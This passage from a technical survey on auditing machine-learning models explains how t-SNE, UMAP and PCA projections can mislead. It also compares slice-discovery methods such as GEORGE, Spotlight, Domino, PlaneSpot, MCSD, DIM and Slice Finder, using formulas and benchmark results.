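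Bergam and colleagues measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each case, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other cases in its own cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.015. They prove that for any dataset with a positive score, there is another with a score arbitrarily close to zero and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was hard to tell apart from the original's.

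The impostor still preserves the order of the distances, so each case keeps the same nearest neighbour. A t-SNE plot can therefore correctly show that the members of a patch are one another's closest matches, even if they are hardly more similar to one another than to the other cases. An auditor who looks for what they have in common may find very little.

The same property can also be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. If many of the numbers in an embedding are just noise, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores it.

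Adding a single point can also make visible clusters disappear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared. In such data, all the points are almost the same distance apart, but the centre is only about 0.71 of that distance from each. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE assigns it much of the probability that had kept the clusters together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points, while PCA still showed the two clusters.

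The researchers chose this point to disrupt the plot, but a similar point could arise by accident, for example if a record's missing values were filled in with averages, which would move it towards the centre. More than one point was needed to do comparable damage to a t-SNE plot of 2,225 BBC news articles, where adding 220 specially constructed points halved the silhouette score. A single added point affected UMAP less, although several could still change its clusters considerably.

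A t-SNE plot can also hide outliers, the cases unlike any others. Bergam and colleagues define a point's outlier number as, roughly, the gap between it and the rest of the data, divided by the width of the rest. They prove that this number can't exceed about 3.3 on a large t-SNE plot, however extreme the original point is. Even the most remote case has neighbour probabilities that add up to 1, so t-SNE has to place it fairly close to something. In practice the plotted number seldom exceeded 0.2.

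They illustrated this with 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters. An auditor looking for a few very unusual people whom a model treats badly could therefore miss them on a t-SNE or UMAP plot.

### When t-SNE does find the clusters

Other proofs are more favourable to t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues, who showed that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as separate clusters on the plot. These results don't conflict with the impostor proof, because they don't show that separate clusters on the plot imply separate clusters in the data, which is the inference an auditor wants to make.

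Guarantees that t-SNE will show clusters present in the data hold only under certain conditions. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) proves a guarantee for a modified t-SNE with a fixed number of clusters. The guarantee requires each cluster to be at least a tenth of the average cluster size. With 10,000 cases and ten clusters, the minimum is 100 cases, so a group of 50 wouldn't be covered. Bergam and colleagues also cite tests by Yang and colleagues on real datasets that contain clear clusters but don't meet the conditions of Arora's proof. In those tests, t-SNE did not show the clusters even with reasonable tuning.

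### How researchers misuse projections

These limits are easy to overlook. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that used projections. They found that misinterpretation was common, although they don't report how many papers made each mistake.

Some papers interpreted the distance between clusters on plots that don't preserve it. Others treated the axes or quadrants of nonlinear plots as meaningful, or drew circles and rectangles around clusters even though the projection might have distorted their boundaries. Many didn't report settings such as perplexity, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tried several values and kept the one that best fitted their hypothesis.

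Some papers also ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates, which is especially risky in an audit. An auditor who selects two patches because they look separate and then tests whether their coordinates differ will probably get a significant result, whether or not the groups are meaningful.

Cashman and colleagues also criticise the frequent use of PCA to identify clusters, and cite evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are better at it. But PCA did better in the tests with outliers and added points. An auditor has good reason to look at both kinds of plot and investigate any disagreement between them.

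The 71 papers most often used projections to confirm that known groups differ. Cashman and colleagues suggest that training a classifier on the full data may be more appropriate for that purpose, since projecting the data discards information.

### Sensitive attributes that the plot does not show

A plot coloured by age may show no pattern even when the data contain a great deal of information about age. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) compares how well different projections recover attributes removed from the data.

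The researchers tried to recover age from answers to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals, with between 1,528 and 4,018 respondents in each of five countries. They also tried to recover age, income and capital gains from 27,024 records from a US census dataset, after removing every column whose correlation with the attribute being recovered exceeded 0.3, so that no single obvious proxy remained.

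Their method, SOMtime, uses a self-organising map, which is a square grid with a "prototype" record at each position. For each real record, the program finds the most similar prototype and adjusts it and its neighbours on the grid to be more like that record. After training, each record has three coordinates, two for its position on the grid and one for its distance from its prototype. Bingham and colleagues measured how closely the third coordinate follows the hidden attribute.

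The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. For PCA, UMAP and t-SNE, the table shows the score for the best single axis or the best combination of axes, whichever is higher.

| Data | Hidden attribute | PCA | UMAP | t-SNE | SOMtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Canada | Age | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
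| Survey, Romania | Age | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Survey, Germany | Age | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Survey, China | Age | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Survey, United States | Age | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Census | Age | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Census | Income | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Census | Capital gains | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

SOMtime has the highest score in every row, but its advantage isn't always large. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them, reached 0.40 for capital gains.

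Bingham and colleagues argue that PCA scores low because it selects directions with large variance, and an attribute may affect many answers slightly without dominating any of these directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because they let PCA keep up to 50 dimensions and the survey has only 22 questions.

It is also unclear why SOMtime does so well. By its formula, the map for Canada has about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 respondents, so the third coordinate measures how closely a very large map has fitted each person. The theorem about preserving attributes covers positions on the grid, not this distance. The result needs replication before auditors rely on the method.

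The low scores for the familiar projections show that a plot without an age pattern is weak evidence that age is absent from the data. An auditor who has people's ages can check more directly by training a model to predict age from the full embedding.

### Checking a projection

The easiest check is to repeat the projection with several random starting positions and several values of perplexity or the number of neighbours. There is little reason to trust a patch that appears only once, but one that appears every time may also be false. "Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles" reports that on some datasets, projections are extremely stable while overfitting noise.

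It therefore helps to change the data as well, for example by leaving out some cases or adding a little noise. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) did this with t-SNE and UMAP, and found that the apparent clusters in one dataset depended on outliers. When it resampled the cases, distances varied much more with UMAP than with t-SNE, even though the two had similar average scores for preserving neighbourhoods.

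One such score is trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, the cases that are close on the plot but not in the embedding. For n cases and neighbourhoods of size k, it is

T(k) = 1 − 2 / [nk(2n − 3k − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The second sum includes only the false neighbours of case i, and r(i, j) is the rank of case j among i's neighbours in the embedding. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranks 11th adds 1 to the penalty, and one that ranks 500th adds 490. Continuity does the reverse, penalising cases that are neighbours in the embedding but not on the plot. Stress, another common measure, compares all the distances on the plot with the original ones.

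These scores can be hard to interpret. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that it isn't obvious what a stress of 0.2 means, or whether k should match the perplexity. An average score can also hide a bad region of the plot, just as average accuracy can hide a group on which a model fails. The auditor should therefore check the patch in question, for instance by counting how many of each member's ten nearest neighbours on the plot are also among its ten nearest in the embedding.

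When an expected group doesn't appear on the plot, van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest checking the links between neighbours before the program places any dots. Their precision score for a case is the share of its total link weight that goes to members of its own group. If a patient with anaemia has links of weight 0.5 and 0.3 to other patients with anaemia and one of 0.2 to a patient without it, the precision is 0.8. Their recall score measures how many of the group's other members the case has links to. If both scores are low, the layout can't bring the group together. If both are high and the group is still scattered, the layout is probably at fault.

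The auditor can also cluster the full embeddings and use the plot only to display the result. If a patch in the plot matches one of these clusters, the match is evidence for the patch that doesn't depend on the projection. Methods such as GEORGE and PlaneSpot cluster after projecting, so their clusters don't provide this independent evidence.

*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) uses a minimum spanning tree to test whether two visible patches are really separate. The tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the cases, calculated from the high-dimensional data. The program counts the paths along the tree that cross from one patch to the other and compares the count with simulations in which both patches belong to a single cluster. Unusually few crossings suggest that the patches are separate.

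In simulations without any separation, the test gave no false positives in 100 runs with 5, 10 or 20 dimensions, and one in 100 with 50 or 100 dimensions. Those simulations fixed the two groups in advance, so an auditor who picks two patches because they look separate may get more false positives.

The test also misses real differences in small samples. On a UMAP plot of immune cells, two patches differed clearly in one measured feature, but the test on 242 cells gave a p-value of 0.87. The p-value fell to 0.17 when Lin and Fukuyama drew 4,000 cells from the wider class that contained the patches, and below 0.01 when they drew 5,000. Many slices in an audit have far fewer cases, so a non-significant result wouldn't rule out a separate group.

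A model can also fail on a group that isn't a separate cluster. In a collection of handwritten digits, Lin and Fukuyama examined two neighbouring groups containing mostly the digit one, written upright in one group and slanted in the other. The test counted 7 crossings, compared with about 11 expected (p = 0.06), and they concluded that the groups were parts of one continuous cluster. A model could still misread the slanted digits far more often than the upright ones, so the auditor needs to compare error rates even when the test finds no boundary.

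## Clustering to find groups where the model does badly

A plain clustering algorithm such as k-means groups similar cases, but the model doesn't necessarily fail on them. If the embeddings come from a separate encoder, the clusters are the same whatever the audited model predicts.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs of faces, half of them taken outdoors. Fifty of the outdoor photographs show a face in profile, and the model gets 40 of those wrong. It makes five errors on the other 450 outdoor photographs and five on the 500 indoor ones, so its error rate is 80% on outdoor profiles and about 1% on everything else. If k-means separates outdoor from indoor photographs, the auditor sees error rates of 9% and 1% and may blame the outdoor light. Asking for more clusters may not help, because k-means could divide the outdoor photographs by background instead of by pose.

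Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that clustering embeddings with the model's loss appended to each one often misses the slices where the model does badly, probably because the rest of the embedding outweighs the loss. If an embedding has 512 numbers that each vary as much as the loss, the loss accounts for only one part in 513 of the average squared distance between two cases.

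Selecting cases by loss alone, ignoring similarity, doesn't work either. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) examined the highest-loss cases in several datasets and found little structure in most of them. Among Amazon reviews, almost all of these cases were labelling mistakes, such as a review that called a CD "a waste of money" but gave it four or five stars. An algorithm therefore has to use both similarity and failure, and the main methods differ in how they combine them.

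### GEORGE

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) cluster cases by similarity and rank the clusters by accuracy. Their method, GEORGE, uses UMAP to reduce the last-layer activations to fewer dimensions, then fits a Gaussian mixture to each class separately. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own centre, spread and share of the cases, and gives every case a probability of belonging to each. GEORGE then retrains the model to do better on the worst cluster.

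Clustering each class separately prevents missed fractures from ending up in a cluster with healthy bone. Within the fracture class, the model classifies clear fractures correctly and faint ones as healthy, so their activations must differ. Sohoni and colleagues show that the larger the accuracy gap between two subclasses, the more separable they must be. For example, if the model detects 95% of clear fractures and 55% of faint ones, the two distributions of activations can overlap by at most 60%. They still may not form two distinct clusters, because clear fractures may shade gradually into faint ones.

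GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score. Standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were often the rare subclasses on which the model did worst. So GEORGE also splits the data into more, smaller clusters, keeps the small ones that the coarser split missed and filters out those that look spurious.

The researchers compared the clusters with known groups. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in that cluster. In every run, GEORGE reached at least the values in the table.

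| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | About half | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using a general image encoder | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Most of the clusters capture the group but also contain many other cases, which can make the performance gap look smaller. The model's accuracy was 95.7% overall, 40.3% on blond men and 56.7% in the worst cluster. If that is the cluster with so few men, the model must have misclassified many of its blond women too. An auditor looking through the photographs might not notice that the model did worst on the men.

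The general encoder, BiT, gave a much purer cluster of blond men, but GEORGE worked better with the model's own activations on the other three datasets.

GEORGE also found a group that the researchers had not specified. In 70% of runs, it split the benign lesions without a patch into clusters. At least 77% of the lesions in one of these clusters had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in any other cluster. The model's AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for lesions without a patch and 0.875 for the biopsy group.

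### Spotlight

GEORGE divides up all the data before it ranks anything. Spotlight, the method of d’Eon and colleagues, instead moves a single round region through the last-layer activations to find where the average loss is highest. Each case i has a weight that depends on the distance between its embedding xᵢ and the region's centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ|xᵢ − μ|², 0)

The number τ controls the size of the region. With τ = 0.25, a case at the centre has a weight of 1, a case one unit away has a weight of 0.75 and a case two or more units away has no weight. The program searches for the μ and τ that maximise the weighted average of the losses ℓᵢ:

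Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

The program starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. Without the minimum total weight S, the region could shrink until it held only the case with the highest loss.

The user has to choose S. In the researchers' tests, regions of about 0.1% of the data were too small to show what the cases had in common, while regions of about 10% included too many cases with low loss. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the program multiplies each loss by 1 − kᵢ/max(k) and searches again, which reduces the influence of cases it has already found.

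On a model that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, five searches found

- faces in profile,
- young children,
- shadowed or partly hidden faces,
- Black faces in poor light, and
- Asian faces.

The examples in GEORGE's worst clusters for the same model had little in common beyond their label. On the Amazon reviews, Spotlight's first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained only on English. One of GEORGE's clusters also contained many Spanish reviews, but only positive ones, because GEORGE clusters each class separately.

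The results on chest X-rays were less clear. Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were easy to spot in a list of the images with the highest losses. The researchers didn't know enough radiology to judge whether the other regions were medically meaningful.

d’Eon and colleagues also created failures artificially. They took 3,000 photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and trucks, chose one subcategory, such as Chihuahuas, and gave its 50 photographs random category labels. Over 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was typically about 0.7. A plain Gaussian mixture sometimes did as well but often did much worse, and GEORGE did worse still. But the test put GEORGE at a disadvantage, because the random labels scattered the 50 photographs across ten classes.

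### Domino

Spotlight uses only the loss, so one region may mix false positives with false negatives. Domino separates them by fitting a mixture model to three things at once: the embedding z, the true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. Each cluster j has a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, a set of label frequencies and a set of prediction frequencies. The program adjusts the clusters to maximise the log-likelihood

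Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

P(j) is cluster j's share of the cases, and γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding. The program alternates between calculating each case's probability of belonging to each cluster and using these probabilities to re-estimate the clusters.

Take a misclassified case that could belong to either of two equally likely clusters, A and B. Its embedding has a density of 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. Both clusters give its true label a probability of 0.9, but A gives its wrong prediction a probability of 0.1 and B gives it 0.8. The probability that the case belongs to A is

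0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1)^γ / [0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1)^γ + 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.8)^γ]

With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, and the probability that the case belongs to A is 0.60. With γ = 1, that probability falls to 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.288), or about 0.16. The case then probably belongs to B, where the wrong prediction is common, even though its embedding fits A better.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments, which would reduce the probability to about one in 700 million. A real embedding has many more numbers, so this setting is less extreme than it sounds. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers with PCA and multiplies the densities for all of them. If each number fits A only 1.2 times as well as B, the embedding favours A by a factor of 1.2¹²⁸, or about 14 billion. The prediction favours B by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, so the case would still go to A. With γ = 1, the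 prediction would contribute a factor of only 8.

The researchers advise raising γ when the slices contain few errors and lowering it when their members have little in common. With a high γ, the program may select a group's failures and leave out its successes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% could make the auditor think the model always fails on such photographs.

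Some of Domino's clusters will contain mostly correct predictions, so it fits 25 clusters and returns those whose label and prediction frequencies differ most. This rule can overlook a cluster that mixes false positives and false negatives. If it contains only ten of each, half the labels and half the predictions are positive, so the difference is zero although every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one almost entirely from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts cases by true label and prediction. Starting from k-means clusters instead gave slices with too many different kinds of error.

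### Testing Domino on planted slices

To measure how often a method finds a weakness, Eyuboglu and colleagues built the 1,235 settings of the benchmark dcbench. Each has a dataset, a trained model and labels showing which cases belong to a slice with poor performance. The researchers planted the slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices:** They reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- **Correlation slices:** They selected the data so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute. The slice contains the cases that break the pattern.
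- **Wrong-label slices:** They gave between 1% and 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

Their criterion for a weakness was that accuracy had to be more than ten percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Recordings of brain activity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
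| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, for example, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected photographs of celebrities so that wearing glasses had a correlation of 0.8 with wearing a necktie, then trained a model to detect neckties. Among people without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall but only about half the time for those wearing glasses. Domino found a slice of 69 photographs, and the ten highest-ranked all showed people with glasses and no necktie, a precision-at-10 of 100%.

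In the full test, each method found slices in one set of data and then applied them to another. The score for a planted slice was the precision-at-10 of the discovered slice that matched it best. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, and no earlier method identified more than 23%.

Precision-at-10 is a lenient score because it ignores everything below the tenth case, so a method could score 100% even if the rest of its slice were unrelated. It also uses the labels to pick the best match, while a real auditor has to work out which of several slices are meaningful. Researchers still prefer it to recall because, as *GH-ESD* explains, a method may split one planted slice into several or merge several into one, and recall then depends heavily on how the researchers match the method's slices to the planted ones.

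#### Which embedding worked best

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping Domino's clustering the same. This comparison also used simulated predictions, which were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% or 80% outside it. CLIP had an average precision-at-10 of 0.57 on natural images, nine percentage points more than BiT and 23 more than an untrained network. An encoder trained on chest X-rays and their reports scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for BiT. On the brain recordings, an encoder trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the activations of a seizure classifier.

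With real trained models on natural images, however, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both were nearly 15 points ahead of the audited model's own activations. The advantage of training on text therefore seems to depend on the setting, but a good general encoder clearly helped.

The audited model's activations did nearly as well on correlation slices, as one would expect if they encode the shortcut. Using the activations therefore hurts the search less when an auditor suspects a shortcut than when the auditor is looking for a rare group.

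#### Which clustering method worked best

The researchers then gave five clustering methods the same text-trained embeddings. On rare and wrong-label slices of natural images, Domino scored 0.64, about twice as much as GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, a simple baseline beat Domino by ignoring the embedding and treating each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice.

In the necktie example, suppose 1,000 people have no necktie and 100 of them wear glasses. If the model detects a necktie on 50 of those 100 and on nine of the other 900, then 50 of the 59 false positives wear glasses. Listing the false positives would give the auditor a fairly pure slice. More than half of the 1,235 settings contain correlation slices, so an auditor should look through the cells of the confusion matrix before trying anything more complicated.

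### PlaneSpot

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, uses a simpler way to keep the embedding from outweighing information about the model's failures. It projects the activations for one class to two dimensions with scvis, which combines t-SNE with an autoencoder, and adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by an adjustable weight, as a third. PlaneSpot then fits a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of clusters with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.

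The method ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A cluster with eight errors in ten cases scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while one with 40 errors in 200 cases scores 0.2 × 40 = 8. The larger cluster ranks higher despite its much lower error rate, which matters to an auditor looking for small groups.

Plumb and colleagues tested the methods on SpotCheck, their benchmark of artificial images. They trained models to detect squares and planted one to three weaknesses in each by mislabelling some of the training images. A cluster counted towards a weakness if at least 80% of the images in the cluster belonged to that weakness. A method counted as finding the weakness if such clusters together contained at least 80% of the weakness's images. In a similar test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%.

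| Method | Weaknesses found, artificial images | Weaknesses found, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

All three methods found far fewer weaknesses in real photographs, even with the lower thresholds. Domino overtook Spotlight on these photographs, partly because it uses CLIP, whose training data probably resemble COCO more than drawings of squares.

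The methods also did worse when a model had more than one weakness. They often merged several weaknesses into one cluster, so an auditor who finds one pattern in a cluster should keep looking for others. On the photographs, narrowly defined weaknesses such as "elephants with people" were harder to find than broad ones such as "zebras". This is a concern for bias audits, where the group of interest may be defined by several characteristics at once.

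### MCSD

Gaussian clusters and Spotlight regions have simple shapes, but similar cases may lie along a curved surface, or manifold, in the embedding space. Two cases on this surface can be far apart in a straight line even though a chain of close neighbours connects them. Yu and colleagues built Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD) to find slices of any shape.

MCSD embeds the cases with a general encoder and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if case j is among the ten nearest neighbours of case i, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice S is

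MC(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

Yu and colleagues measure a slice's coherence by counting how many of each member's ten nearest neighbours also belong to the slice and averaging the counts, so the score can't exceed 10. The score doesn't show whether a person can recognise what the members share.

The program gives each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σ wᵢ ≤ αn

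where ℓᵢ is the loss, n is the number of cases and α is the largest share of the data that the slice may contain. The researchers set α to 5% for small datasets and 1% for larger ones. The cases with the greatest weights form the slice.

λ sets how much a link counts relative to a unit of loss. With λ = 1, adding a misclassified case with a loss of 3 and no links to the slice raises the total by 3. Adding a correctly classified case with a loss of 0.1 raises it by 16.1 if the case and eight members are all among one another's nearest neighbours. MCSD can therefore include correctly classified cases that lie among the misclassified ones, which makes a slice less likely to exaggerate the error rate. On photographs of blond people, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the slice's compactness from 3.4 to 8.1 and the model's accuracy on it from 19.6% to 33.8%, compared with 76.4% on all blond people.

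Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the 886 publicly available dcbench settings, all of which use natural images. The table gives the average precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness for every type of slice, but this is weaker evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. It is slower than the other methods, taking 39 seconds on 3,056 photographs compared with 1.3 seconds for Domino.

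In the sample the researchers showed, the method's slice of blond people contained only men, while Domino's was more mixed. Adding photographs of blond men to the training data raised accuracy in the worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random photographs raised it to only 42.4%.

Because MCSD needs only a loss for each case, it also works on tasks other than classification. It found a slice of night-time photographs when applied to a model that locates pedestrians in driving scenes. The model's average precision, a measure of how well it finds and locates objects, was 53.8% in this slice and 71.4% overall.

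### When the test counts a real failure as wrong

A method scores well on a test with planted slices only if it finds the slices that the researchers planted. Suppose they train a model to do badly on people with glasses, and it also happens to do badly on photographs taken at night. A method that returns the night photographs has found a real failure, but its precision-at-10 may be close to zero.

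Among people who were not blond, MCSD found a slice of women in photographs with a vintage, twentieth-century look. The model's accuracy was 75.7% on this slice and 98.2% on all people who were not blond. The dataset has no label for vintage photographs, so a test built from its labels could not be used to confirm the finding. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) objects that such tests measure only whether a method can rediscover errors that someone has already annotated.

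Domino's test addresses this problem by simulating predictions with errors scattered at random outside the planted slice, so there is probably no other meaningful slice to find. But simulated predictions have no activations, and real models don't make their remaining errors at random. Plumb and colleagues add that weaknesses planted by mislabelling may differ from natural ones.

The planted slices are not always weaknesses either. Yu and colleagues found that the dcbench models did better on several of them than overall. The team therefore scored only the worst slice in each setting, which makes its figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

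There may be no single correct list of slices. In a *HiBug2* (2025) experiment, fixing one slice also improved accuracy on others that overlapped with it. Several slices may therefore reflect the same weakness, and a method that reports them as one slice isn't necessarily wrong.

The rankings also change from test to test. PlaneSpot came first in its developers' tests and last in those by Yu and colleagues. Spotlight, Domino and MCSD each did best overall in the paper that introduced them. d’Eon and colleagues suspect that the Domino researchers ran Spotlight with too low a learning rate.

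Such settings can greatly affect the results, and an auditor has no planted slices to tune them on. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 20, for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means in its comparison. That score doesn't measure whether the model fails in the clusters. An auditor can instead repeat the search with several settings and more than one method, and treat every slice returned as a lead to check. Finding no slices is weak evidence that the model has no hidden failures, since Domino missed 64% of the slices in its own developers' test.

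## Describing what the members of a slice share

A slice discovery method returns a list of cases, and the auditor still has to work out what they have in common. One approach, which *HiBug2* calls "slice-then-tag", is to find the slice first and then look for words that describe it. The other, "tag-then-slice", is to label every case with named attributes, such as "indoors" or "wearing glasses", and then search combinations of these attributes for high error rates.

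### Matching a slice with a phrase

Domino can describe its slices because CLIP places images and text in the same embedding space. The auditor supplies a list of phrases, and Domino embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to images that are more likely to belong there, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. The description is the phrase t with the highest value of

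z_t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

Suppose CLIP produced only two numbers, one for how clearly an image shows a face and one for how clearly it shows glasses. In the class of people without a necktie, the average is (0.9, 0.1), and in one slice of that class it is (0.9, 0.3). The phrase "a face" has the embedding (1, 0), and "a person wearing glasses" has (0.7, 0.7). Measured against the slice average alone, "a face" scores 0.90 and the phrase about glasses scores 0.84, although "a face" fits every photograph in the class. Subtracting the class average from the slice average leaves (0, 0.2), which gives the phrase about glasses a score of 0.14 and "a face" a score of 0.

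Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this step on natural images with thousands of candidate phrases. They counted how often the name of the planted slice, or a synonym, ranked first or in the top ten.

| Type of slice | Right name first | Right name in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

An auditor who reads ten phrases has roughly an even chance of seeing the right one, but still has to recognise it among the other nine. Domino also can't return a phrase that isn't on its list of candidates. Some descriptions from methods of this kind make no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which *HiBug2* quotes from earlier work. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP may reproduce social biases when it describes a slice, because it learned from images and text on the web.

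### Captions and language models

Later methods take their words from captions instead of a fixed list. Bias-to-Text, for example, generates a caption for each image and extracts keywords from the captions. It scores each keyword by how much better the keyword matches the misclassified images in a class than the correctly classified ones.

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, examines classes that contain several groups on which a model performs poorly. One of their models classified 54.6% of aquatic mammals correctly, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. An earlier method by Jain and colleagues looks for a single direction in the embedding space that separates correct predictions from errors, so it can't tell beavers from whales.

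Zhang and colleagues' method, DIM, looks for several directions with partial least squares. Each image has a CLIP embedding x and a short list z of facts about the audited model's response, such as its loss and whether it was right. Within each class, DIM finds the directions w and h that maximise the average of

(w · x)(h · z)

The images' positions along the direction w vary with the model's behaviour. DIM removes what this direction explains, then searches for the next one. Finally, it assigns each held-out image to the direction on which the image scores highest and measures the model's accuracy in each resulting group.

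To describe a group, DIM retrieves similar images and their captions from LAION-5B, a large image-text dataset, then uses ChatGPT to summarise the captions. In one model's "dog sled" class, the summaries for the two worst groups mentioned people skiing on snow and a lot of dogs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model may rely on snow and dogs instead of the sled.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, DIM detected 57.5% of the weak subgroups, compared with 45.0% for the method of Jain and colleagues and 35.0% for Domino. Picking two subgroups at random from each class would find 40% on average, because each class has five subgroups and two of them are below the median accuracy. A version of DIM that used PCA and no information about the model's behaviour found 52.5%, so most of DIM's success probably came from the CLIP embeddings.

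### Searching combinations in a table

The columns of a table already have names, so a program can search for slices that come with a description. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which defines a slice as a combination of conditions, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". It first divides numeric columns, such as age, into ranges.

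Slice Finder compares the average loss L in a slice with the average loss in the rest of the data. It measures the gap by its effect size:

φ = √2 × (L_slice − L_rest) / √(σ²_slice + σ²_rest)

where σ² is the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. The table shows results for a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000.

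| Slice | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Professional occupation | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

People in professional occupations have a higher average loss than men but a smaller effect size, because each group is compared with everyone outside it. Men are compared with women, whose average loss is 0.22, so the gap is 0.19. People outside the professional occupations have an average loss of about 0.33, so that gap is only 0.12.

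#### Large slices or large gaps

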